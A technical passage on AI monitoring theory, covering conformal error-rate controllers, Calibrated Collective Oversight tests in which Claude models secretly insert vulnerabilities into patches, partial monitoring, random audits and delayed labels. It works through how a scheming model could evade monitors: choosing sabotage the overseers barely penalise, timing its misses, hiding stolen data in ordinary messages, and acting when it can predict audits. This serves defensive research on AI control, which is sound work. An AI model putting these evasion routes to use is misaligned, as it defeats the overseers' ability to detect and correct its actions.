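Let $\lambda_t$ be the monitor's caution in round $t$, with 0 for the laxest threshold and 1 for the strictest. The loss $\ell_t$ is 1 if a harmful action gets through and 0 otherwise. After each round, the controller sets

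$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate of misses per action and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a miss raises caution by about 0.01, and 999 rounds without a miss bring it back down.

Adding up the updates for a whole year cancels every value of $\lambda$ except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t = \alpha T + \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

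This is pure arithmetic, so it holds for any behaviour by the model. It limits the number of misses only if $\lambda$ cannot grow forever. Suppose the strictest threshold prevents all losses. Then $\lambda$ can only fall once it has reached 1, and since no step exceeds $\eta$, it never rises above $1+\eta$. The number of misses is therefore at most

$$\alpha T + \frac{1-\lambda_1}{\eta} + 1.$$

This guarantee is better than those of Hedge or a calibrated forecaster in two ways. It holds even if the model knows the threshold before it acts, so the monitor doesn't need to randomize in secret. It also bounds the actual misses rather than comparing them with the misses under a fixed threshold, so an operator doesn't have to ask how the model would have behaved under different monitoring.

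Gibbs and Candès also prove that the error rate cannot stay below the target, because the laxest setting in their method outputs an empty set, which is always wrong. A monitor's laxest setting, however, incurs no loss while the model behaves well, so $\lambda$ can fall far below 0. With the step size and target above, it would fall from 0 to −5 after half a year without harm. The model could then get about 600 harmful actions through in a row before the monitor reached its strictest threshold. Resetting $\lambda$ to 0 whenever it becomes negative reduces this to about 100. The upper bound still holds, because a reset only makes the monitor more cautious.

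### When full caution fails to prevent loss

Lekeufack and colleagues slightly relax the requirement that some setting stop all losses at once. They require only that there be some level of caution such that, over $K$ rounds at or beyond it, the average loss is no higher than the target. The final 1 in the bound then becomes $K$. They point out that such a setting always exists for prediction sets, which can include every possible answer, but may not exist for other decisions.

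Even a monitor that can block every action can fail to meet the condition. In the earlier example, the model has an account on a server the monitor doesn't cover, so it does damage in every round whatever the monitor blocks. The controller then raises its caution without limit, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also fails if the strictest setting sends actions to reviewers who miss 40% of the harmful ones.

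The loss must also exclude alarms. Flagging everything would add 0.01 units a round, ten times the target of 0.001, so a controller that counted alarms would have no safe setting. The guarantee therefore puts no limit on alarms. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, similarly notes that a rule that blocks everything can satisfy conformal certificates for AI agents. Ray adds that assuming a block has no external effect ignores delays and retries, and that error rates measured without blocking may not reveal the true harm of blocking once it changes what the agent proposes next.

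### A target low enough for rare harm

With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\eta = 0.01$ and a lax start, the bound for a million rounds is $1{,}000 + 100 + 1 = 1{,}101$ misses, but there are only 100 harmful actions to miss. The controller would do almost nothing, because harmful actions arrive about once every 10,000 rounds and 999 quiet rounds are enough to undo the effect of a miss.

To match the good threshold in the running example, which misses 20 harmful actions, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.00002. The starting term also has to shrink, because at 100 it equals the number of harmful actions. One way is to start at the strictest threshold, but with $\eta = 0.01$ the controller would then need 5 million rounds, or five years, to relax fully. The other is to raise $\eta$ to 1, which gives a bound of 22 misses from a lax start. A single miss then moves the monitor from its laxest threshold to its strictest,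 and it needs 50,000 rounds, about 18 days, to relax fully again.

The amount of work this blocks depends on the detector. If the scores are as good as in the running example, some threshold meets the target with 1,000 alarms. If harmful actions get the same scores as harmless ones, the monitor can hold misses to 20 out of 100 only by flagging everything for 80% of the year, for a loss of 8,000 units. If a model does harm whenever the threshold is not at its strictest setting, it gets about 20 actions through, and the monitor flags nearly everything else. When detection fails, the controller therefore raises so many alarms that an operator will at least notice.

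An operator can get a more useful bound by updating only after harmful actions, whether caught or missed. The same sum then runs over harmful actions, and $\alpha$ becomes the share of them that the monitor may miss. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a lax start, at most 31 of the 100 get through. However, a model that attempts 10,000 harmful actions could get 2,011 through, and the monitor relaxes only after it catches a harmful action. In both versions, the operator has to find out about misses. The version that updates every round treats an undiscovered miss as a round without a miss, and the version that updates only after harmful actions skips it.

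### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the controller to AI agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, chooses among several possible actions, whereas an ordinary monitor allows or blocks a single action.

1. The agent proposes candidate actions and gives each a utility score $U(a)$. The candidates include a safe default $a_0$, such as doing nothing.
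2. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, each give every candidate a score $q_i(a)$.
3. Each candidate receives a penalty for differing from the default, $\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$.
4. The system carries out the action with the highest $U(a) - \lambda_t \Delta(a)$, observes the loss, and updates $\lambda$ as above.

The penalty adapts attainable utility preservation, an earlier method for discouraging side effects. It uses absolute differences, so it also penalises actions that the overseers consider much safer than the default.

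If the default never causes a loss and every other candidate has a positive penalty, there is some level $\bar\lambda$ at which the system always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first $n$ rounds is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value. They also show that the dependence on $(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta$ can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

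This bound depends on the harmful action that the overseers find hardest to recognise. To rule out harm, $\lambda$ may have to reach $B/\kappa$, where $B$ is the largest utility advantage over the default and $\kappa$ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If $B = 1$ and one kind of sabotage has a penalty of 0.01, $\lambda$ may have to reach 100, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the starting term alone allows 10,000 losses. A model trying to evade oversight would look for this kind of action. Each round of feedback delay also adds one loss to the bound, so labels that arrive a day late add about 2,740 losses at the running example's pace.

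The main experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues with tests. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to insert a security vulnerability designed by Claude Opus 4.6 into the highest-effort patch. The lowest-effort patch was the default. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each call saw four random files from the project. The last column below, calculated from the published results, shows the share of issues an operator would solve by ignoring the reviewers and choosing at random between the highest-effort patch and the default, with odds that give the same rate of vulnerabilities.

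| Rule | Vulnerable patches | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the highest effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

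The vulnerability rates stay close to the targets, but this mostly shows that the update works. Even if the reviewers' scores were noise, the update would push the rate towards the target by making the controller use the default more often. Compared with random choice, the reviewers add about one to four solved issues out of 300.

A low target can make the controller block much of the work. In a simpler version of the experiment, 30% of the issues involved an attempted vulnerability, and five overseers checked for specific problems such as dangerous code or unnecessary changes. With a target of 5%, the system accepted vulnerable patches on 6.3% of issues and stopped 79% of the attempts, but it fell back on the default for 66% of issues. With a target of 20%, it stopped only 33% of the attempts and used the default for 21% of issues.

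The controller helps most when the model's behaviour changes. Overman and Bayati compared it with a majority vote among overseers whose acceptance threshold was refitted to all past data. When the share of issues with an attempted vulnerability jumped from 20% to 80% for 100 issues, the vote let through vulnerable patches on 18.2% of those issues, against a target of 5%. The controller did so on 6.1%. Repeating the main experiment with models from the GPT-5.4 family gave rates of 4.7% with ten overseers and 7.1% with one, with the same target.

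They also tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can gain by behaving unethically. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and average reward from 54 to 49. In *Pendragon Rising*, violations fell from 30% to 8.2% and reward from 435 to 332. A third test used a simulated grid where the number of animals an agent might harm varied with the season. At nearly equal rates of harm, about 22.5%, the adaptive controller earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed penalty.

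All three tests gave the controller a loss after every step. In the software test, the experimenters knew which patches had the secret instructions. In the grid, the simulator counted the animals harmed. In the games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the player and, in separate calls, also counted the violations. Those calls also determined which action was the default, and only violations beyond the default's counted as losses, so the default's loss was zero by definition. A deployed monitor has no such source of truth, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that labels often arrive sparsely or come from a fallible judge. They also describe the method as less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Their lowest target, 1%, is 100 times the rate of harmful actions in the running example.

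### Which rounds carry the errors

The guarantee limits the total number of misses but not when they happen. If it allows 20 misses, the model can save them for the 20 actions that most advance its objective. The standard update controls only the frequency of violations, so *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) constrains their cost separately.

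A controller can meet its target on average and still fail at a particular moment, as Lekeufack and colleagues' own robot experiment shows. The robot had to cross a crowded area while keeping an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest pedestrian. With the smallest of four step sizes, it averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. The three larger step sizes let it react quickly enough to avoid collisions.

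A monitor can meet the target without looking at any data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a trivial forecaster that gives the largest possible prediction set in most rounds and an empty set in the rest. The equivalent monitor for $\alpha = 0.00002$ flags everything for 999,980 rounds and nothing in the last 20. Its regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the paper also requires low regret, over every stretch of time instead of only the whole year.

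Low regret cannot replace the error-rate guarantee. The update is a form of gradient descent on the pinball loss, which for a monitor is $1-\alpha$ times any shortfall in caution and $\alpha$ times any excess. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that against an adversary, low external regret on this loss doesn't guarantee any useful error rate. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a forecaster that is always slightly too cautious. A monitor that is always slightly too lenient is more worrying. Suppose every action is harmful and stopping it takes caution $S$, but in round $t$ the monitor uses $S - 1/\sqrt{t}$. It misses every action, yet its regret is below 2,000 over a million rounds because the shortfalls become tiny.

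Low swap regret gives a better guarantee. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness assumptions, low swap regret on the pinball loss is equivalent to hitting the target error rate separately among the rounds that used each threshold. The trivial monitor fails this test if the model does harm in the 20 lax rounds, since the error rate in those rounds is 100%. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) defines a stronger condition that applies to each combination of threshold and group of actions, much like calibration within groups.

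Ramalingam and colleagues also extend the original update to many overlapping groups. Their general bound on a group's excess errors is of order $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. The excess grew much more slowly in their experiments. For a few separate groups, an operator could run one controller per group, but each controller's bound has its own starting term. In the earlier example, 60 of the 2,000 actions that read stored passwords were harmful. The bound for a controller with $\eta = 0.01$ and a lax start allows more than 100 misses, so it would hold even if the monitor missed all 60. The bounds are much weaker if the monitor sees only some of its losses. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a bound that allows about 40,000 errors above the target for ten thresholds and a million rounds.

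### Oscillation without an attacker

Large steps let a controller react quickly, but Gibbs and Candès warn that such steps also make it swing between too much caution and too little. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this swinging is unavoidable if the operator requires the error rate to match the target closely.

Suppose the model's actions follow a fixed random pattern, and one threshold has an error rate of exactly 0.001. Over a million rounds, that threshold would produce about 1,000 misses, give or take 32 by chance. A controller that must stay within a fixed number of misses of the target has to keep moving away from this ideal threshold to cancel the chance variation. Gui and colleagues show that the controller's results must differ from the ideal threshold's in a number of rounds proportional to $T$, the total number of rounds.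 If the operator tolerates deviations of order $\sqrt{T}$, the controller no longer has to differ that often. Their algorithm uses an ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the total number of misses is about to leave the permitted range.

A monitor does not need a minimum number of misses. Gui and colleagues also analyse limits that are tighter on one side than the other, and the looser side determines the growth rate. An operator who strictly caps misses but accepts any number below the cap can therefore avoid the extra penalty, at least in how it grows with time.

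### Controlling the average of the worst losses

When some harmful actions are much worse than others, an operator may want to control the worst losses instead of the average. Conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure in finance, is the average loss in the worst share $p$ of rounds, such as the worst 10%. Whether a loss belongs to the worst 10% depends on the losses in all the other rounds, so the measure isn't a sum of separate losses for each round, and the simple update doesn't control it.

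Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, get around this with a formula from 2000 that expresses the same quantity as a minimum over a cut-off $c$:

$$\min_c \; \Big\{ c + \frac{1}{pT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(R_t - c,\, 0) \Big\},$$

where $R_t$ is the loss in round $t$, between 0 and 1. For a fixed $c$, this is an average over rounds. Their algorithm therefore runs two learners at once. One chooses $c$ with low regret, and the other adjusts the monitor's caution by the usual update, with the expression for the current $c$ as its loss. Whatever the sequence, the average of the worst losses exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$.

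The constant grows roughly as $1/(4p^2)$. For the worst 10% of a million rounds, the excess is at most about 0.03. For the worst 100 rounds (the number of harmful actions in the running example), the bound is about 25,000, although no loss can exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when the tail contains at least about 16,000 rounds. Some of this is slack in the proof, since the lower bound for the learner that chooses $c$ is only about 0.04 for the worst 100 rounds.

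Chen and colleagues ran two experiments, with tails covering the worst 10% to 25% of rounds. In the first, the algorithm filtered toxic responses from Llama 3.2-3B while the share of highly toxic candidates changed over time. An existing classifier, rather than human raters, scored toxicity. With a target of 0.1 for the average loss in the worst 15% of rounds, the algorithm stayed close to the target, whereas a fixed threshold set on the first 1,000 samples was far too strict. In the second, the algorithm divided money between US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. The average of the worst losses rose modestly during crises such as 2008 but stayed near the target over the whole period.

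## Harm the monitor never observes

Hedge, calibrated forecasters and error-rate controllers all require feedback on whether each action was harmful, including the actions the monitor allowed. A monitor with less feedback can sometimes still have a guarantee, depending on what feedback follows each possible decision.

### Seeing only the loss of the threshold in use

Under bandit feedback, the monitor sees the loss from the threshold it used, but not the loss that any other threshold would have produced. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because gamblers see only the results of the machines they play. An operator is in this position if they can measure damage and review time in each round but can't reconstruct what would have happened under a different threshold.

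The EXP3 algorithm adapts Hedge to this situation. In each round it does the following.

1. Draw a threshold with probability proportional to its weight, as Hedge does. Call this probability $p$.
2. Observe the loss $\ell$ of that threshold and divide it by $p$.
3. Multiply that threshold's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell/p}$ and leave the other weights alone.

The division in step 2, called importance weighting, makes up for the rounds in which the monitor did not use the threshold. If a threshold drawn with 5% probability would lose 1 unit, EXP3 records a loss of 20 when it draws that threshold and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. The estimated losses are therefore correct on average for every threshold. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, a regret bound for the estimated losses then carries over to the real ones.

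The estimates can be very large, however, and this weakens the bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* shows that for $K$ thresholds, expected regret is at most the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln K + \frac{\eta}{2}\,(Q_1 + \dots + Q_T),$$

where $Q_t$ is the sum of the thresholds' squared loss estimates in round $t$, each multiplied by that threshold's probability. With probability $p$, a threshold contributes $p$ times a square of at most $1/p^2$, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore at most 1, and $K$ thresholds contribute at most $K$ per round. The best learning rate then gives a bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$.

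For ten thresholds and a million rounds, this bound is about 6,786 units, roughly six times Hedge's. If the operator doesn't know the number of rounds in advance, a decreasing learning rate gives $2\sqrt{KT \ln K}$, or about 9,600 units, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). Audibert and Bubeck (2010) remove the logarithm with a different weighting rule in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*. The resulting rate, $\sqrt{KT}$, is the best possible up to a constant. It also holds against adaptive adversaries if the comparator is the threshold with the lowest expected loss over the algorithm's random draws.

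### When allowed harm looks harmless

Bandit feedback requires a missed harmful action to show up as a loss. Somebody will notice if an agent deletes a production database, but if it copies a customer file to an outside server, the log may look the same as after a harmless action. EXP3 would then record a loss of 0 for every action it allowed and 0.01 for every alarm, so it would drift towards the threshold that never raises an alarm, whatever the model did.

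Logs that cover only alarms are misleading too. In the running example, a good threshold flags 1,000 actions, 80 of them harmful, and misses 20 other harmful ones. An operator who examines only the flagged actions finds just the 80 and may conclude that the monitor catches every harmful action.

Partial monitoring is the general theory of such problems. It describes a game by two tables, one for losses and one for feedback, with a row for each decision and a column for each thing the other player can do. The monitor knows both tables. After each round it sees the feedback entry for that round, but not necessarily the loss. Every game with finite tables belongs to one of four classes, according to how fast the best achievable regret grows in the worst case:

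| Class | Growth of regret | Value for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

The values in the last column ignore constants and logarithms. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) proved the classification for almost all games with two outcomes, such as harmless and harmful. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed it for all finite games. Both papers assume an oblivious adversary, but the lower bounds also apply to an adaptive one because it can ignore the monitor. A game is trivial if one decision is best whatever the model does. For example, flagging everything would always be best if alarms added no loss.

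The class depends on whether the monitor can estimate the difference between the losses of two decisions. It doesn't have to estimate either loss on its own. Lattimore and Szepesvári call decisions $a$ and $b$ globally observable if there is a function $v$ such that

$$\sum_{c} v(c, \Phi_{ci}) = \ell_{ai} - \ell_{bi} \quad \text{for every outcome } i,$$

where $\Phi_{ci}$ is the feedback after decision $c$ and outcome $i$, and $\ell_{ai}$ is the loss from decision $a$. The monitor can then choose its decisions at random, divide $v$ by the probability of the decision it took, as EXP3 does with losses, and get an estimate of the difference that is right on average. The pair is locally observable if feedback from $a$ and $b$ is enough, along with feedback from any decision that ties with them whenever they tie with each other.

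The game's difficulty depends only on pairs of neighbouring decisions, where the best choice can switch directly from one to the other as the model's behaviour changes. The game is easy if every such pair is locally observable, hard if every pair is globally observable but some are not locally observable, and hopeless otherwise.

### Inspections that reveal the truth

Consider a monitor that either allows an action or stops it for an inspection that always finds the truth:

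| Decision | Loss if harmless | Loss if harmful | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1 | None |
| Inspect | 0.01 | 0.01 | Whether the action was harmful |

This game is called apple tasting, after a grower who can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and cannot sell it afterwards. The game is easy, and Antos and colleagues explain why. Regret depends only on differences between losses, so subtracting the loss of allowing from both entries in each column leaves regret unchanged. Allowing then always loses 0, and inspecting loses 0.01 if the action was harmless and −0.99 if it was harmful. The monitor can therefore always compute the loss of the decision it made, and EXP3 needs no other feedback. With two decisions, the bound is about 1,665 units for the year.

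The choice between inspecting and allowing an action is difficult here only when about 1% of actions are harmful. At that rate, inspecting loses about as much as allowing, so the monitor can learn by inspecting with almost no extra loss.

A monitor may instead get feedback only on the actions it allows, because nobody examines the ones it blocks, while allowed harm eventually comes to light. Spam filters are often in this position, since people rarely look in their spam folders. This game is easy too, but the monitor learns only by exposing the operator to harm, which algorithms that ask a mentor try to avoid.

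Most monitors choose between rules that depend on the action, such as thresholds on a score. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) prove that if every mistake costs 1 unit, the best achievable regret for a set of rules over $T$ actions lies between $\sqrt{LT/8}$ and $3\sqrt{LT\ln T}$. $L$ is the set's Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when one of the rules is always right and the learner sees the correct answer after every action. For ten thresholds $L$ is 3, so over a million actions the range is about 610 to 19,300 units.

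Missing feedback can lead to many more mistakes, even when one of the rules is perfect. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many kinds of command is harmful. A monitor that sees all harm can allow everything until its first miss and then block that kind, so it makes one mistake. Now suppose the monitor sees harm only in the commands it inspects, and the model issues 1,000 kinds of command, including the harmful one, 1,000 times each. Inspecting each kind once produces 999 false alarms, while never inspecting the harmful kind produces 1,000 misses. Raman and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes for this set of rules grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

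Applied work on apple tasting usually assumes a more predictable opponent. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) discusses credit card fraud, where a company learns whether a transaction was fraudulent only by investigating it. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar choice between a cheap and an expensive language model, where using the cheap model's answer never reveals whether it was correct. In both papers, the probability of each outcome depends on the observed features in a fixed way that the learner can discover. A model that changes how it hides harm would violate this assumption.

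### Information at a price

Suppose instead that the monitor blocks actions automatically and nobody examines them. It can also send an action to an expert, who stops any harm and reports the truth but costs five times as much as a block:

| Decision | Loss if harmless | Loss if harmful | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1 | None |
| Block | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |
| Send to expert | 0.05 | 0.05 | Whether the action was harmful |

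Blocking always incurs a smaller loss than asking the expert, but asking is the only source of information. This makes the game hard, and a rough calculation shows where the $T^{2/3}$ rate comes from.

Suppose about 1% of actions are harmful and the monitor must determine whether the true share is above or below that figure. After $m$ expert reports, its estimate is typically off by about $0.1/\sqrt{m}$. Acting on an error of that size for $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds loses up to about $100{,}000/\sqrt{m}$ units, and each report adds another 0.05 units of loss. The total loss is smallest at $m = T^{2/3} = 10{,}000$ reports, where the reports account for 500 units and the estimation error for up to about 1,000. If the share of harmful actions changes unpredictably, the monitor has to spread its reports over the year.

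The loss incurred to get information can by itself determine a game's class. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a spam filter that loses 1 unit for a wrong guess, or $c$ units if it answers "don't know" and sees the correct label. When $c$ is positive but at most 1/2, the game is easy, because "don't know" is a best answer when spam and ordinary email are equally common. When $c$ is above 1/2, the game is hard, because one of the guesses is always better than "don't know". In the table above, the class changes at 0.01 units, the loss for a block.

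Some common ways of exploring fail in hard games. An optimistic algorithm picks whichever decision would be best under the most favourable assumptions that fit its data, so it would never consult the expert. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) uses information-directed sampling instead. In each round, this method chooses the mix of decisions with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained, so it can pick a decision with high expected regret for the information it provides. The paper's analysis covers random noise around a fixed truth, but not an adversary.

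Reviewing more agents does not necessarily slow the growth rate of a monitor's regret. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (Zhang and Tewari, 2023) studies a learner that repeatedly ranks the same items and sees the truth only about the top $k$. An operator might similarly rank 100 agents by risk each day and investigate the riskiest. If the loss counts every pair of agents in the wrong order, regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ even when the operator investigates 98 of them, and drops to $\sqrt{T}$ only at 99. If the loss depends only on how many harmful agents are among the top few, investigating one agent each day is enough for $\sqrt{T}$ regret.

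### Harm that no check reveals

Now take away the expert:

| Decision | Loss if harmless | Loss if harmful | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1 | None |
| Block | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |

This could describe a model that hides stolen data in ordinary-looking messages, using a code that neither software nor reviewers can detect. The monitor's records are the same whether every message is harmless or every message is harmful, so it must behave the same way in both cases. If it blocks a share $x$ of messages, its expected regret is $0.01xT$ in the first case and $0.99(1-x)T$ in the second. Blocking 99% of messages minimizes the larger of the two, but that regret is still 9,900 units a year, nearly as much as from blocking everything.

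Because blocking loses so little here, the hopeless game's regret over one year is no worse than the general rate for hard games. Over ten years, though, regret becomes ten times as large in the hopeless game and less than five times as large in a hard one. When blocking loses more, regret is much worse even over one year. If a block loses 0.1 units, the unavoidable regret is 90,000 units. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's version, where wrongly blocking is as bad as wrongly allowing, it is 500,000.

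Hiring more reviewers does not change the class if they see the same thing in both cases. To change the class, the operator needs a different source of evidence, such as a record of what arrived at the other end.

### Random audits

An audit is a thorough examination of an action chosen at random, whether or not the monitor flagged it. Suppose an operator audits each action with a probability of 1%, or about 10,000 actions a year. On average, one of the 100 harmful actions will be among them. The chance that none is:

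$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

With the good threshold, only 20 harmful actions get through, and the audits have an 82% chance of missing them all. An operator would need to audit about 3% of actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 harmful actions. If an operator audits 1% of actions and finds nothing, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 300 harmful actions got through.

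Audits estimate totals even less precisely. With importance weighting, each harmful action an auditor finds counts as 100, so the estimated total is always a multiple of 100. Its standard deviation is about 100, as large as the true total. Reducing the standard deviation to 20 would require auditing 20% of all actions.

Frequent harm is much easier to detect. With 1,000 harmful actions in the year, the chance that a 1% audit misses all of them is about 1 in 23,000.

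Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, determined how low regret can be when the learner may ask for only $m$ labels. The rate is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}}$$

for $N$ thresholds. With ten thresholds and 10,000 labels, it comes to about 15,200 units, ignoring constants, which is more than the 10,000 lost by flagging everything. To keep regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the operator has to label a fixed share of all actions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that a learner can be no-regret if its number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of $T$. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so that result has little bearing on a single year.

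The rate allows for a full unit at stake in every round, and is again too pessimistic for rare harm. The monitor knows the loss from an alarm without an audit, so it has to estimate only the harm it let through. If the operator audits a share $q$ of actions and there are at most $H$ harmful ones, the inequality behind EXP3 gives a regret bound of

$$\sqrt{2\ln N\left(\frac{H}{q} + 100\right)},$$

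provided the operator tunes the learning rate to $H$. The 100 comes from the million alarm losses of at most 0.01 each, squared and added up. With 100 harmful actions and a 1% audit, the bound is about 216 units. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a regret of only 70 in the running example, so it satisfies this bound too. Excluding it would take an audit rate of about 10%. If an audit costs as much as an alarm, those audits would lose about 1,040 units a year, ten times the loss from the harm itself. At these prices, auditing makes sense mainly as insurance against a model that does far more harm than expected.

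Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) note in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* that, in the worst case, flipping a coin is the best way to decide which actions to label. They also give an algorithm that needs fewer labels in easier cases. If thresholds holding a share $x$ of the total weight would flag an action, the algorithm obtains a label with probability of about $4x(1-x)$, so it almost always does so when the thresholds are evenly split and rarely when they agree. When every mistake counts as 1 unit, Hedge's bound of 1,073 units still holds. If one threshold is clearly better than the rest, the number of labels grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

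This saving is a concern when looking for new kinds of sabotage. The algorithm rarely queries an action when nearly all the weight is on thresholds that allow it. This doesn't increase regret, since thresholds that agree on an action have the same loss, but it means the algorithm rarely queries harmful actions with low scores.

Labels can be far more useful if they arrive before the decision. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that can ask $k$ times which choice is best before choosing. With $k = 100{,}000$, the learner's regret bound for ten thresholds is about 460 units, compared with a rate of about 4,800 when the same number of labels arrive after the decision. But with $k = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 43,000 units, and asking before the decision has no guaranteed benefit.

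### Wrong and late labels

Hedge's regret bound holds for any sequence of labels, including wrong ones. When labels are wrong, the bound applies to the losses in the log, which may differ from the real losses.

Suppose 1.5% of a model's actions are harmful, and reviewers label every action but mistake 40% of the harmful ones for harmless. An alarm stops an action regardless of how the reviewer labels it. Only 0.9% of actions are labeled harmful, which is below the 1% at which flagging becomes worthwhile, so a monitor that learns from these labels ends up allowing everything. Measured by the labels, allowing everything loses 9,000 units a year and flagging everything loses 10,000, so the monitor has no regret. Its actual loss is 15,000 units, so its actual regret is 5,000, which grows in proportion to $T$.

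No algorithm can detect this problem from its own regret. The same log could have come from a model with 0.9% harmful actions and perfect reviewers, in which case allowing every action would be right. Unless the reviewers' error rate is known, the monitor must act the same way in both situations, and in at least one of them its regret will be at least 833 units a year.

If the operator knows that reviewers miss 40% of harmful actions, they can correct the estimate by dividing the recorded share by 0.6. The operator can measure this miss rate by mixing known harmful actions into the reviewers' work. But a model may switch to a kind of harm that reviewers miss more often, in which case the measured rate no longer applies.

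Labels that arrive late do less damage than labels that never arrive. If every label is $d$ rounds late, the monitor can run $d+1$ copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each copy has all its earlier labels before its next turn. Summing the copies' regret bounds gives Hedge's usual bound multiplied by $\sqrt{d+1}$. A delay of one day, or 2,740 rounds, raises the worst-case bound for the year from 1,073 to about 56,000 units. A delay of a month raises it to about 310,000.

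It is worse to treat harm as absent until someone discovers it. If data theft typically comes to light after three months, the log for the last three months will look clean even if thefts occurred, and a monitor that relies on it will flag fewer actions. The operator can avoid this by waiting three months before accepting that an action was harmless, but the monitor then receives feedback later.

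### Audits the model can anticipate

Audits are much less informative if the model can predict them. Suppose a model predicts most audits, so that only 0.1% of its harmful actions are audited instead of 1%. If it takes 100 harmful actions, an operator who counts each one discovered as 100 will estimate about 10 on average, and cannot detect the error from the data. If the model predicts every audit, the estimate is always zero and the game is hopeless.

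Even a random schedule can reveal too much about when checks will come. *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning* (Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that may check a continuous stream of data only $S$ times. A simple strategy is to divide the time into $S$ equal blocks and check once in each, at a random moment. This works against a stream that does not react. But after each check, no other check comes until the next block, so an adaptive stream can change its behaviour for the rest of the block. The learner never observes the changed behaviour, and its regret can be at least $T/4$, however many checks it makes.

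The same would happen to an operator who audits exactly one action in every block of 100. A model that detects the audit can do harm unobserved for the rest of the block, which is about half of its actions.

Devulapalli and colleagues solve this by starting a new block at each check and drawing the next check at random from within it, so a check can come at any moment. If blocks have length $\Delta$, the probability that the next check has not yet happened a time $u$ after the last one is $1-u/\Delta$. Multiplying the loss found at each check by this factor corrects the estimates so that they are right on average. For a set of rules with Littlestone dimension $L$, regret is then of order $T\sqrt{L/S}$, up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better. For ten thresholds and 10,000 checks, that is about 17,300 units. A monitor can get the same protection by deciding whether to audit each action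 with a separate coin flip, because a recent audit then gives no information about the next one.

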